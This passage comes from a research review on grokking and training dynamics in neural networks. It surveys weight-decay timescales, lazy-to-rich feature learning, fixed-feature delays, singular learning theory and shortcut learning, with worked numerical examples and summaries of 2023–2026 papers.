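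|w_t|² = (1 − ηλ)^(2t) · |w₀|²

The squared norm has fallen by a factor R when

t = ln R / (−2 ln(1 − ηλ)) ≈ ln R / (2ηλ)

With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and R = 10, the time is about 11,500 steps. Halving either η or λ doubles the time. Raising R from 10 to 100 also doubles it, because the time is proportional to log R.

Measured delays follow the same pattern. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined 293 runs on modular arithmetic and on sparse parity, where the label is the product of a few of the inputs. In the runs that grokked, the delay was close to inversely proportional to both η and λ. It also grew with the logarithm of the ratio between the squared norms before and after grokking (a correlation of 0.91). Predictions of the delay made when a network had just fitted its training data were off by 35% on average.

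Two runs with the same η and λ can shrink their weights at very different speeds, because the optimiser affects the constant in the formula. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) analysed training with momentum, where each step also repeats a fraction β of the previous one. If the decay is added to the gradient, momentum amplifies it and the time becomes about (1 − β) ln R / (2ηλ). With β = 0.9, the 11,500 steps fall to about 1,150. The AdamW optimiser applies the decay directly to the weights, so momentum does not shorten the time in this way.

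Even with the right constant, the formula gives a timescale rather than the length of the delay. Howe's networks used AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so decay alone would have reduced the squared norm tenfold in about 1,150 steps. The median run took 17 times as long to generalise. Decay shrinks the weights, but gradient updates partly offset this because smaller weights produce smaller scores and a higher training loss.

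A delay can also occur when the norm does not shrink at all. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes experiments that held the total weight norm constant by rescaling the weights during training. The networks still grokked, and the delay grew exponentially with the chosen norm, rising roughly ninefold between 0.85 and 1.15 times a critical norm. A likely reason is that large weights produce large scores. When the correct answer's score leads by 10, the gradient of the loss is around 0.00005, and when it leads by 20, around 0.000000002, so the training data have almost no further effect on the weights.

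The formula also doesn't predict which solution will replace the old one. Multiplying all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms by 0.9 multiplies every score by 0.81, which leaves the highest-scoring answer for every input unchanged. Uniform shrinkage therefore cannot turn a network that has memorised its training pairs into one that can add.

Weight decay alone favours neither solution, so the loss has to. In an invented example, memorisation needs a squared norm of 80 to give the correct answers a score of 10, and the Fourier algorithm needs only 20. As decay lowers the scores, the gradient restores them mainly through the weights where a small change has the largest effect, so the Fourier algorithm's share grows. This argument depends on the task. Truong and colleagues show that the Fourier solution has the smaller norm under assumptions specific to modular addition.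 On sparse parity, the norm was higher at the end of training than when the network first fitted its data, and none of the 15 runs showed a delay. Truong and colleagues suggest that their law applies wherever competing solutions differ in norm, which could include shortcuts and core features.

### From lazy to rich

The norm measures the size of the weights but not what they compute. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) instead attributes the delay between fitting the training data and generalising to a change in how the network uses features. The network first trains in the lazy regime, where its features stay nearly fixed. These features are enough to tell the training examples apart but predict new ones poorly. Later the network enters the rich regime, where its features change, and it finds a solution that generalises.

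Kumar and colleagues expect generalisation to lag behind fitting under three conditions. The initial kernel must be poorly aligned with the labels, since otherwise the first fit would already generalise. The training set must be large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that test loss falls along with training loss. The network must also start in the lazy regime. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) adds a formal analysis of what drives the change, in which the network quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts among solutions that fit the training data equally well, towards those with smaller weights.

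Kumar and colleagues varied laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. When α is large, a very small change in the weights is enough to fit the labels, so the features need not change much. They also divided the learning rate by α² to keep update sizes comparable.

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, point out that this correction suits squared error and plain gradient descent. They trained their transformers with cross-entropy and an adaptive optimiser, which already makes step size nearly independent of gradient size. With α = 10, the correction therefore makes each step about 100 times smaller and slows AdamW's weight decay by the same factor. Larger values of α delayed grokking when the correction was applied, but smaller values delayed it when the correction was omitted. Because the effect of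 α reversed when the learning rate changed, these results cannot show that laziness caused the delay.

Singh and colleagues also found that features changed continuously throughout training. When they moved the transformer's normalisation step, the delay changed a great deal. All four main variants eventually developed periodic structure in their embeddings (the vectors that represent the input numbers), and it appeared earlier in the networks that generalised earlier.

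In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the representation stays unchanged until the jump, tracking it separately from the readout. They measured the representation's critical dimension, which is the smallest number of random directions onto which it can be projected with at least an even chance that the classes are linearly separable. A lower critical dimension means a more robust separation. If the representation did not change until the jump, its critical dimension would stay level and then drop.

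The measure fell gradually on modular addition, sparse parity and a task of combining permutations. Roughly 20% to 80% of its total fall on training examples, and 5% to 50% on test examples, came before accuracy on new data began to rise. These figures include the initial fitting period, and a share of 5% is close to what a lazy phase would give, so the evidence against a strict lazy phase is strong for some tasks and weak for others.

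To study the readout, Chou and colleagues measured how well the last layer's tangent kernel matched the labels. Before grokking, the match was much better on training examples than on test examples, and the gap closed as the network generalised. They conclude that the readout quickly settles on a fit to the training set while the representation improves slowly. The evidence for this is indirect, because the last layer's kernel consists of the dot products h(x) · h(x′) between representations. It shows which labels a readout could learn quickly but doesn't measure the readout's weights.

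Comparing the network with a fresh linear probe is a more direct test, and it cast doubt on one well-known example of grokking. Liu and colleagues had produced grokking on the MNIST digits by starting with greatly enlarged weights and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Chou and colleagues found that during the delay, the gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe, and the probe's accuracy was falling. The representation was therefore getting worse while the readout overfitted. Final test accuracy was about 80%, whereas a support vector machine, a much older method, reaches nearly 98% on the task. With ordinary starting weights and the full training set, both the delay and these problems disappeared.

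### A delay without new features

The main rival to any feature-learning account is that a delay can occur when the features are fixed. A model with two weights is enough to show how. Let the score be θ · φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed representation and θ = (θ₁, θ₂) is the readout. There is one training example, with φ = (1, 0), the correct score is always 0, and the loss is half the squared error. Gradient descent with weight decay gives

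θ₁ ← (1 − η − ηλ) θ₁

θ₂ ← (1 − ηλ) θ₂

The training example has no effect on θ₂, so only decay changes it. If both weights start at 1, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the squared error falls below 0.01 after 22 steps on the training example and after about 23,000 steps on a new example with φ = (0, 1). Only the model's use of the representation changes during this time, while the representation itself and the tangent kernel, which here is φ(x) · φ(x′), stay the same.

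Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, can fit its training data early, generalise poorly for a long time and eventually generalise well. Their theorem covers any target that the fixed features can express, given enough training examples and even more features. The number of steps to generalisation is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, so a small enough λ makes the delay arbitrarily long. For 100 training examples, 1,000 random features, a learning rate of η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, their bound implies that generalisation occurs no earlier than about step 12,000. Larger starting weights lengthen the delay, because weight decay has more to remove in the directions that the training data do not constrain.

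Kim separates those directions into ones that affect predictions on new data, like θ₂, and ones that affect no predictions. Only the first kind can delay generalisation. Kim confirmed this in a linear model by enlarging the weights along the first kind of direction after fitting. A tenfold enlargement left every training prediction unchanged and, at the measured rate, postponed generalisation by about 1,100 steps.

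A late jump in accuracy can also occur in linear models. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) showed that the jump may come from the way accuracy is defined rather than from a transition from memorisation to understanding. In the two-weight model, the error on the new example falls by a steady 0.02% per step. If a prediction counts as correct once its squared error is below 0.01, accuracy on that example stays at zero for 23,000 steps and then rises to 100%.

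Grokking requires neither a neural network nor weight decay. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves, and reports that adding irrelevant numbers to the inputs could lengthen the delay between fitting and generalising. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) presents a solvable model that groks without weight decay or any other regularisation.

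The delay's dependence on 1/(ηλ) therefore cannot show whether features changed. Kim trained a small network on addition modulo 17 with 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and momentum, and the delay scaled almost exactly as it does in the linear model. Kim does not conclude that the network's features were fixed, and lists the creation of new features among the things the theory does not explain.

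### The error that remains after fitting

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derive the same timescale for networks whose features do change. Their theory covers networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^D. For a two-layer ReLU network without offsets, D = 2. Weight decay keeps pulling the outputs of such a network towards zero, so training with squared error settles where the pull of the remaining error balances the decay. Let Λ be the strength of the tangent kernel along some pattern in the target, which measures how readily training can change the output along that pattern. If the kernel is fixed, the missing fraction of the pattern is

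Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

where λ is the weight decay rescaled to match the size of the loss. With λ = 0.01 and D = 2, the network misses 2% of a pattern with Λ = 1 and 67% of a pattern with Λ = 0.01. Every training answer can still be correct, because the correct answer only needs the highest score.

The missing part then acts on the features. For a single pattern of size y in a two-layer network, Pracher and colleagues obtain

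dΛ/dt = 2λ · ( ay / (Λ + 2λ) − Λ )

where a measures how strongly correcting the error along a pattern strengthens the kernel there. The first term makes the kernel grow and the second is weight decay. If the target does not contain the pattern, y is zero and Λ decays to nothing. If ay = 1 and λ = 0.01, Λ rises to about 0.99. Weight decay thus has two roles in this theory: it removes features that the task does not need, and it maintains the error that builds the ones it does.

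The leading factor 2λ sets the rate, so the number of steps again scales with 1/(ηλ). Stronger decay also lowers the value at which Λ stops growing. If generalisation requires Λ = 0.9 and ay = 1, a rescaled decay above about 0.106 prevents generalisation.

The derivation follows one pattern at a time and assumes that a is positive and roughly constant. Pracher and colleagues tested the predictions on addition modulo 23, using 7,560 small networks covering a grid of learning rates and weight decays, and 1,890 transformers. The time to generalisation scaled as 1/(ηλ) in both types of network. In the small networks, very strong weight decay prevented generalisation, and even stronger decay prevented the networks from fitting the training data, as predicted.

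These grids support the timescale but provide little evidence of how much the features grew. Pracher and colleagues fitted a starting value and a threshold for Λ, along with a correction factor of about 25, to match the boundary between networks that grokked in time and those that did not. The fitted starting value and threshold differ by only 0.03%, so they treat these as effective quantities rather than measurements of the kernel.

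Pracher and colleagues tested more directly whether features changed. They trained a network on addition modulo 97, computed its tangent kernel at several checkpoints, and divided out the kernel's overall size. Periodic structure in the kernel kept strengthening between steps 3,000 and 20,000, mostly after training accuracy had levelled off. The kernel of a fixed-feature model stays constant during training, so this strengthening is evidence that the network's features were changing.

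Another experiment used 40 pairs of networks, with the same starting weights and data within each pair. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel towards that of a network already trained on the task. After that, both had the same objective. The networks given the penalty took about 13,500 steps on average to reach 50% accuracy on new input pairs, compared with 20,200 for the others. This fits the prediction that a stronger start along the task's patterns shortens the delay. However, the already trained network's data would have included about half of the input pairs held out from each of the other networks. The penalty used only averages over answers, not individual input pairs, but those averages still supplied information about the structure of the task.

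### Changing the structure directly

If the delay is the time that task-related structure takes to form, adding that structure should shorten the delay, and adding equally strong but unsuitable structure should not. Howe tested this by adding a term to the loss throughout training, without changing the starting weights. The term pulled together the representations of training pairs in the same group and pushed apart those of pairs in different groups. Only the grouping differed between conditions.

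The true grouping put pairs together if they had the same value of (a + b) mod 97, which the training labels already specify. A second grouping used (a − b) mod 97, which is wrong for the task but requires the same sines and cosines to represent. A third shuffled the labels at random while preserving the group sizes, so a network could satisfy it only by memorising the groups. The true grouping also doubled or tripled the weight norm. To control for this, Howe trained networks without the extra term and rescaled their weights at each step to match the norms from the true-grouping runs.

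| Training | Runs that generalised within 50,000 steps | Earliest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | 5,500 |
| True grouping | 22 of 30 | 2,000 |
| Grouping by difference | 14 of 15 | 12,950 |
| Shuffled grouping | 0 of 20 | none |
| Ordinary, with matched norms | 0 of 15 | none |

The grouping mattered, since the true and shuffled versions had the same form, strength and group sizes. The larger norm cannot explain the fast runs, because in ordinary training it prevented networks from generalising at all. Those networks' scores grew to around 10,000, and their embeddings never developed the periodic structure.

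The results support a weaker claim about speed. At the highest of three strengths, six of the ten runs with the true grouping generalised sooner than ordinary training from the same start, and the best was 2.75 times as fast, but two did not generalise at all. At the two lower strengths, the typical run was slower than ordinary training. The shuffled grouping withheld useful structure, but it also required memorisation for the whole run, and at full strength it delayed even the fitting of the training pairs to between 10,000 and 15,000 steps. Its failure shows that an incompatible requirement can block generalisation, but does not by itself show what delays generalisation in an ordinary network.

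A companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), tested a grouping that was learnable but based on the size of the numbers, which periodic features cannot express. Howe reports that only 1 of 15 runs with this grouping generalised, so the shuffled grouping did not fail simply because it was random. Another grouping used no labels and only paired (a, b) with (b, a). All 15 runs with it generalised, with a median speed-up of 2.7 times, and applying the term only briefly, early in training, gave nearly all of the benefit.

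The norm still affected the delay when the structure was right. When Howe kept the true grouping but held the norm at 45, near its usual value after grokking, all ten runs generalised, typically 8.6 times as fast as ordinary training. According to the companion paper, ordinary training with a fixed norm could be just as fast, but only at exactly the critical norm. With the grouping, training stayed fast over a wide range of norms. Both the representation and the norm therefore influence the delay, and neither result shows that one accounts for the other's effect.

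Howe also found that in all 51 runs that generalised, at least one of two measures of structure passed a threshold before the network generalised. As with Sivasankar's networks, this early structure is only weak evidence about what determines the delay.

### Compatible and competing explanations

Most of these explanations are compatible because they address different parts of the process. The Fourier analysis identifies the solution that replaces memorisation. The efficient-circuit argument gives a reason why weight decay favours that solution, and ηλ sets how fast decay acts. The lazy-to-rich account and the spectral theory describe how the features for the new solution can form. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) adds a solvable case in which the plateau grows with the logarithm of 1/θ₀, where θ₀ is the starting size of the core feature. This is consistent with the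 finding that early help with the right structure shortens the delay. Free-energy accounts, such as *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), instead propose that random noise in the gradient drives the change.

Some stronger versions of these explanations do compete. A strictly lazy phase, with no feature learning until the jump, is hard to reconcile with the gradual changes that Nanda, Chou and Singh and their colleagues measured, but a milder version, in which features change slowly at first, is compatible with them. Some networks grokked at a constant norm, which conflicts with the claim that the delay is simply the time the norm takes to shrink. Some models also grok without weight decay, so no explanation based on it can cover every case.

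The fixed-feature and feature-learning explanations also predict different results when one freezes a network's representation at a checkpoint during the plateau and fits a new, regularised readout to the same training examples. In the two-weight model, a new readout that starts from zero is correct on new data immediately, because the old readout was the only obstacle. If the new readout also fails on new data, the representation probably still lacks something the task needs. The kernel measurements and the effects of different groupings suggest that the delay in modular addition comes mostly from the representation, while much of the delay in the MNIST example came from the readout.

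Language models differ from the networks in these experiments because their loss never comes close to zero. Ordinary prediction error could therefore drive the late turnover of features that Bayazit and colleagues found, even without weight decay. None of the grokking experiments tests whether prediction error or weight decay causes this turnover.

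## Are sudden changes real, or gradual changes measured coarsely?

When a network groks, its accuracy on new examples jumps, but the structure behind the new answers may have been developing for a long time. Researchers often call such a jump a phase transition, but they use the term for three different claims. The weakest is that a score, such as test accuracy, jumps. A stronger claim is that a measure of the network's internals, such as the accuracy of a probe, jumps. The strongest is that the network passes between two distinct states, as water does when it freezes. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the way a score is computed can turn a smooth change into a jump.

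### Scores that exaggerate a change

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right independently with probability p, and an answer counts only if every step is right. The model then solves a fraction p¹⁰ of such problems.

| Accuracy per step | Share of ten-step problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

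When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of solved problems only reaches 0.11. A further rise to 0.95, half as large as the first, takes the share to 0.60. Someone who saw only the final answers would see a plateau and then a surge, even if p rose at a constant rate.

This argument comes from a debate about model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric produces many of these jumps. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found mostly smooth curves when they replotted the results with continuous measures, but accepted that some real discontinuities could exist. The same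 arithmetic applies within a single training run, where p rises with training rather than with model size.

Multiple-choice tests can also make a gradual change look sudden. If a model's probability for the correct one of four options rises from 0.24 to 0.26 while the other three share the rest equally, its answer switches from wrong to right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact-match accuracy with a continuous score where possible, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

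Some thresholds still appear when performance is measured with continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two large sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy began to improve only once the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain value. Two continuous scores, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), began to improve at the same point, so scoring answers as right or wrong can't fully explain the threshold. But these curves plot performance against loss, not training steps, so they don't show that the models changed quickly.

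The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another case, in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text. How well models learned the biographies changed sharply with model size and with the share of biographies in the mixture, even when measured by validation loss. This case also compares separately trained models, which can differ sharply even if each one learned gradually.

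### Jumps that a smooth loss hides

A continuous measure can also mislead by making sudden changes look gradual. Suppose ten skills each account for a tenth of the loss that a network can remove, and the network learns them one after another, taking 100 steps for each. The total loss then falls steadily for 1,000 steps, even though the network learns each skill in a short burst.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such bursts by splitting the loss in two ways. They followed each example separately, and they divided each change in its loss among different directions in weight space. For an example x and a direction b, the contribution is approximately

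(b · g(x)) × (b · Δw)

where g(x) is the list of slopes of the loss on x, one for each weight, and Δw is the change in the weights between two checkpoints. If the slope along b is −2 and the weights move 0.1 along b, that movement lowers the loss on x by about 0.2. The full method, called POLCA, adds a correction for curvature. It uses the directions in which the loss curves most at successive checkpoints, then groups examples whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

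The first test used a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 147 + 238, the network has to carry a 1 into the tens column, and Kangaslahti and colleagues wanted to know whether POLCA would find this skill without any information about carrying. Groups based on ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but at most 51% of the examples in any group required a carry. With POLCA, the purest group reached 97%. POLCA groups the examples separately for each direction, so it has more chances to produce a pure group, but a group from one of the top two directions already reached 90%.

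After step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, 36% of groups had a breakthrough with POLCA and none did with ordinary loss curves. This comparison measures timing rather than sharpness. A breakthrough is dated to the point where a curve's slope changes most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. Some of the plotted curves do change abruptly, though.

In a second network, with 40 million weights and trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. For some groups, movement along the same line in weight space improved predictions for one and worsened them for another. Improvement along one direction can also offset worsening along another for the same example, so a sudden change in one direction's contribution need not cause a sudden change in the network's predictions. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the arithmetic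 network every 20 steps, which would take a lot of computation for a large model.

### Number representations that grow smoothly

The clearest case of gradual growth is in periodic representations of numbers, like those in small networks that have grokked modular addition. In language models, these representations mostly have periods of 2, 5 and 10. A pattern with period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it has the same value for 7, 17 and 27.

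In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of web text and tracked its vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. They measured the strength of each periodic pattern in these vectors and how accurately a linear probe could predict a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. Both measures rose smoothly throughout training, with no phase transition.

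The two measures can disagree in a trained network. An LSTM, an older type of language model, had a stronger period-10 pattern than the transformer, but a probe could not recover the last digit from its vectors. A strong pattern means only that the average vectors for different last digits are far apart, and the groups still overlap if the vectors in each group are scattered widely enough around their average. The pattern appears even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the text, so it is weak evidence of learning, and the smooth rise in probe accuracy is more informative.

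Fu and colleagues then trained the same kind of transformer only on sums up to 999. With the AdamW optimiser, one run grokked and another never generalised. The same architecture can therefore learn about numbers gradually, suddenly or not at all, depending on the data and the random start.

The growth may be smooth because ordinary text gives many partial clues about numbers, which a model could pick up at different times. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe for the last digit scored 85 after normal training, 45 when no training sequence contained more than one number, and 29 when the numbers in each sequence were swapped for those of another. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their probe also averages over many numbers, so it could hide jumps for individual ones.

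### Why some probe curves rise faster than others

Sharp and gradual changes can also occur in the same run. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed 37 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, from the early-training run of the smallest OLMo 2 model. Each probe had to distinguish between the two sentences in pairs with similar wording. In the simple moral pairs, the sentences differed by a single word that carried the moral meaning, such as "betrayed" versus "greeted". In the contextual pairs, the differing words were mild, and the moral meaning depended on the rest of the sentence, as in lying to one's parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother.

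| Property | Accuracy from word counts alone | First checkpoint at 70% | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Positive or negative adjective | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning in context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammatical correctness | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The probes for single words rose steeply within one 1,000-step interval, while the other two took roughly 3,000 to 5,000 steps. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that a model can learn a feature abruptly when individual words reveal it, but only gradually when it has to combine several words. The order in the table fits this explanation, since the properties easiest to recognise from word counts appeared first.

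The contrast in sharpness is less certain than the order. Reblitz-Richardson does not claim a true discontinuity, because the checkpoints are too far apart to show one. In a second set of measurements, the simple moral probe scored 59% at the start, 73% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000, so much of its rise came after the first interval. The contextual curve is also an average over four ways of splitting the examples, two of which reached 70% at step 4,000 and two at step 7,000. Averaging four curves that rose abruptly at those steps would produce a gradual one. Averaging cannot explain the grammar curve's gradual rise, because that curve comes from a single split.

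Better evidence for gradual learning comes from a probe trained on three types of contextual sentence and tested on a fourth type that shared almost no cue words with them. The probe's accuracy rose from 55% at the start to 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% at step 9,000. A classifier that only counted words reached about 60% on the same test.

Probe accuracy can't measure much further change once it is close to its ceiling, so Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded the smallest noise level at which a probe's accuracy fell below 60%. The lower this level, the more fragile the representation. Suppose a single activation is +1 for moral sentences and −1 for neutral ones. The probe is perfect without noise, and its accuracy falls to 60% when the noise has a standard deviation of about 4. If training doubles the activation to +2 and −2, accuracy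 without noise stays at 100%, but the noise needed to lower it to 60% doubles to a standard deviation of about 8.

One weakness of critical noise as a measure is that it depends on the overall size of the activations. In the OLMo 2 model, the average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000 while probe accuracy stayed level. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to the same overall size, the critical noise changed only from 13.8 to 15.0, so most of the apparent late change was a change in scale.

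The measure did detect a small difference in a fine-tuning experiment. Reblitz-Richardson took the checkpoint at step 1,000 and trained it further on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. Peak probe accuracy was 74% to 75% in every case. After rescaling, the critical noise was 1.37 for the model trained on statements, 1.75 for stories and 1.87 for Darwin. The difference between statements and stories was barely statistically significant.

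### Two solutions competing

To show that a network has undergone a phase transition in the physical sense, researchers need to define its states and explain why it switches between them. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, does both for an idealised Bayesian learner. Such a learner assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, rather than adjusting a single set, and shifts probability towards the sets that fit the examples as they arrive. A state is a region of weight space that holds almost all the probability.

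After n examples, the probability of a region is proportional to e^(−F), where F is its free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here L is the average loss per example at the best weights in the region. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how complex the solution is. Researchers also write weight decay as λ, but the two are unrelated.

The second term comes from measuring the volume of plausible weights. With n examples, the learner can barely distinguish weights whose average losses differ by less than about 1/n. Near the best weights, the volume of weights within ε of the lowest loss shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so the plausible volume is about n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives λ ln n. If the loss depends on a single weight as w², the plausible range is |w| < √ε, so λ is 1/2. If it depends on w⁴, λ is 1/4, and a weight that has no effect adds nothing to λ. A solution with a low λ is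 simple in the sense that many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well.

Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.50 and λ = 10, while a more accurate but more complex one has L = 0.49 and λ = 30. Their free energies are equal when

0.01n = 20 ln n

which happens near n = 19,800. At 10,000 examples the simple solution has the lower free energy, 5,092 against 5,176. At 40,000 the complex one does, 19,918 against 20,106. If these are the only two regions that matter, the simple solution's share of the probability falls from 99% to 1% over about 1,000 examples around the crossing. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, define a first-order phase transition in this way, as a period when two separate regions both hold substantial probability.

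The n in this formula counts examples, not training steps. Howe's modular-addition networks trained on the same set of about 2,800 pairs throughout, so n stayed constant while they grokked. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats grokking as a choice between regions of weight space. If two solutions fit the training pairs equally well, the one with the lower λ has the lower free energy, but the difference in free energy does not determine how many steps gradient descent needs to find it.

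### The local learning coefficient in transformers

To estimate λ at a checkpoint, researchers take many noisy gradient steps from it while pulling the weights back towards it, and measure the average rise in loss. A small rise means many nearby settings of the weights work well, so λ is low.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with 3 million weights and divided training into stages where the estimate briefly levelled off. Up to step 900, the model learned which tokens tend to follow one another. It then learned common phrases of three or four tokens until step 6,500, when attention heads that attend to the previous token began to strengthen. Induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. They found no significant change in the last stage.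 Other training runs gave similar divisions.

λ detected these stages, most of which the total loss curve did not reveal. The stages lasted thousands of steps, so they were periods of development rather than sudden jumps. The heads that later formed the induction mechanism had begun to work together before step 6,500, although neither their attention patterns nor the model's outputs showed it then. Hoogland and colleagues use the word "drives" in their title, but they leave it to future work to establish whether changes in λ cause the other changes.

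In the example with two solutions, λ rises at the crossing, but in the language model it fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. It also fell for a long period in a second transformer, which learned to fit linear relationships from examples in its input. Many weights in that network's normalisation layers went to zero during this period, which may partly explain the fall. A lower λ at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues know of no theory that accounts for the stages in which λ falls.

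In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) found a closer match to the theory. They trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese on a grid, where the cheese was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed for the top-left region, collecting the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change, the agent's shortfall from the best possible reward dropped sharply while the estimated λ rose.

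Lee and colleagues tested another prediction, that the effect of one training example on the loss for another should peak during a transition. They found such peaks in a two-layer linear network that learned broad categories before narrow ones. But each category's strength in a linear network rises along a smooth S-shaped curve, so we cannot tell from such a peak whether the network switched between two states or grew quickly but continuously.

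### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The main objection to applying this theory is that networks are not trained by Bayesian updating. Elliott and colleagues write that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but describe its link to stages in ordinary training as a conjecture. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) treats whether the theory predicts which solution gradient descent selects as a central open problem. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) partly links the two by showing that gradient descent with added noise and a small learning rate is pulled towards more degenerate solutions, those with more freedom to vary the weights without changing the loss. This could favour simpler solutions even when n is fixed.

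The estimates of λ also have problems. The theory defines λ at a minimum of the loss, and a language model in mid-training is not at one. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanies Hoogland and colleagues' paper, calls using λ there a "slight sleight of hand" and defends it mainly on the grounds that the resulting stages match independent measurements. The noisy steps used to estimate λ can also diverge, stop too early or move to a better solution, and settings that work at the end of training can fail near the beginning.

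*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) compared estimates with known values. For linear networks of limited rank, the fitted curve had the right shape but was about 11% to 13% too low. The estimates were also too low for polynomials of degree d, where theory gives roughly d/2. Lakkapragada attributes this to different coefficients giving the same function when the inputs cover a limited range, but two different polynomials cannot agree over a whole interval. A more likely cause is that high powers of small numbers are almost zero (0.5²⁰ is about 0.000001), so the estimator treats their coefficients as if they had no effect.

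Lakkapragada also tested whether free energy predicts how long grokking takes. The hypothesis, borrowed from chemical reaction rates, was that the logarithm of the delay changes in proportion to the difference in free energy before and after grokking. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. A line fitted to their delays had a negative slope, which Lakkapragada counts as support, but the fit was weak. The paper is also inconsistent about the sign of the free-energy difference, so it is unclear whether the hypothesis predicts a negative or a positive slope. The analysis leaves out the 332 networks that did not grok, some of which might have done so with more training.

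In a second test, on 60 very small networks that pass through several arrangements of their features, the sign of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions. The chemical analogy may also call for a different quantity, because the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between the two states, not on the difference between their energies. Lakkapragada leaves measuring such a barrier in a neural network to future work.

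## When do networks pick up shortcuts, and what makes them drop them?

A network can rely on a shortcut early in training and on the core feature later. This can happen because the core feature gains more influence over the network's output, even if the representation still encodes the shortcut. Most of the evidence is for this kind of change.

### Which feature comes first

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses artificial data in which the researchers could control how hard a shortcut is to learn and how often it predicts the label correctly. Each input is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1. The core feature is the parity (the product) of c of these numbers and always equals the label. The shortcut is the parity of s other numbers, and it gives the wrong label for a share m of the training examples, the exceptions.

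A parity of more numbers is harder to find. For a particular choice of starting weights, Qiu and colleagues calculated how strongly the first gradient step favours each feature. When n is large, the pull towards the shortcut divided by the pull towards the core feature is roughly proportional to

(1 − 2m) · n^((c − s)/2)

If the two parities are equally long, the ratio is 1 − 2m, which is below 1, so the core feature has the head start because it is right more often. If the core parity is two numbers longer, the ratio grows in proportion to n, and even a fairly unreliable shortcut gets ahead. Reliability can only multiply the ratio by a factor between 0 and 1, but a difference in difficulty can change it without limit.

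The order is similar in a simple image task. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks to tell low digits from high ones when the digits' colour also predicted the label. The networks learned colour quickly, and digit shape became dominant only later.

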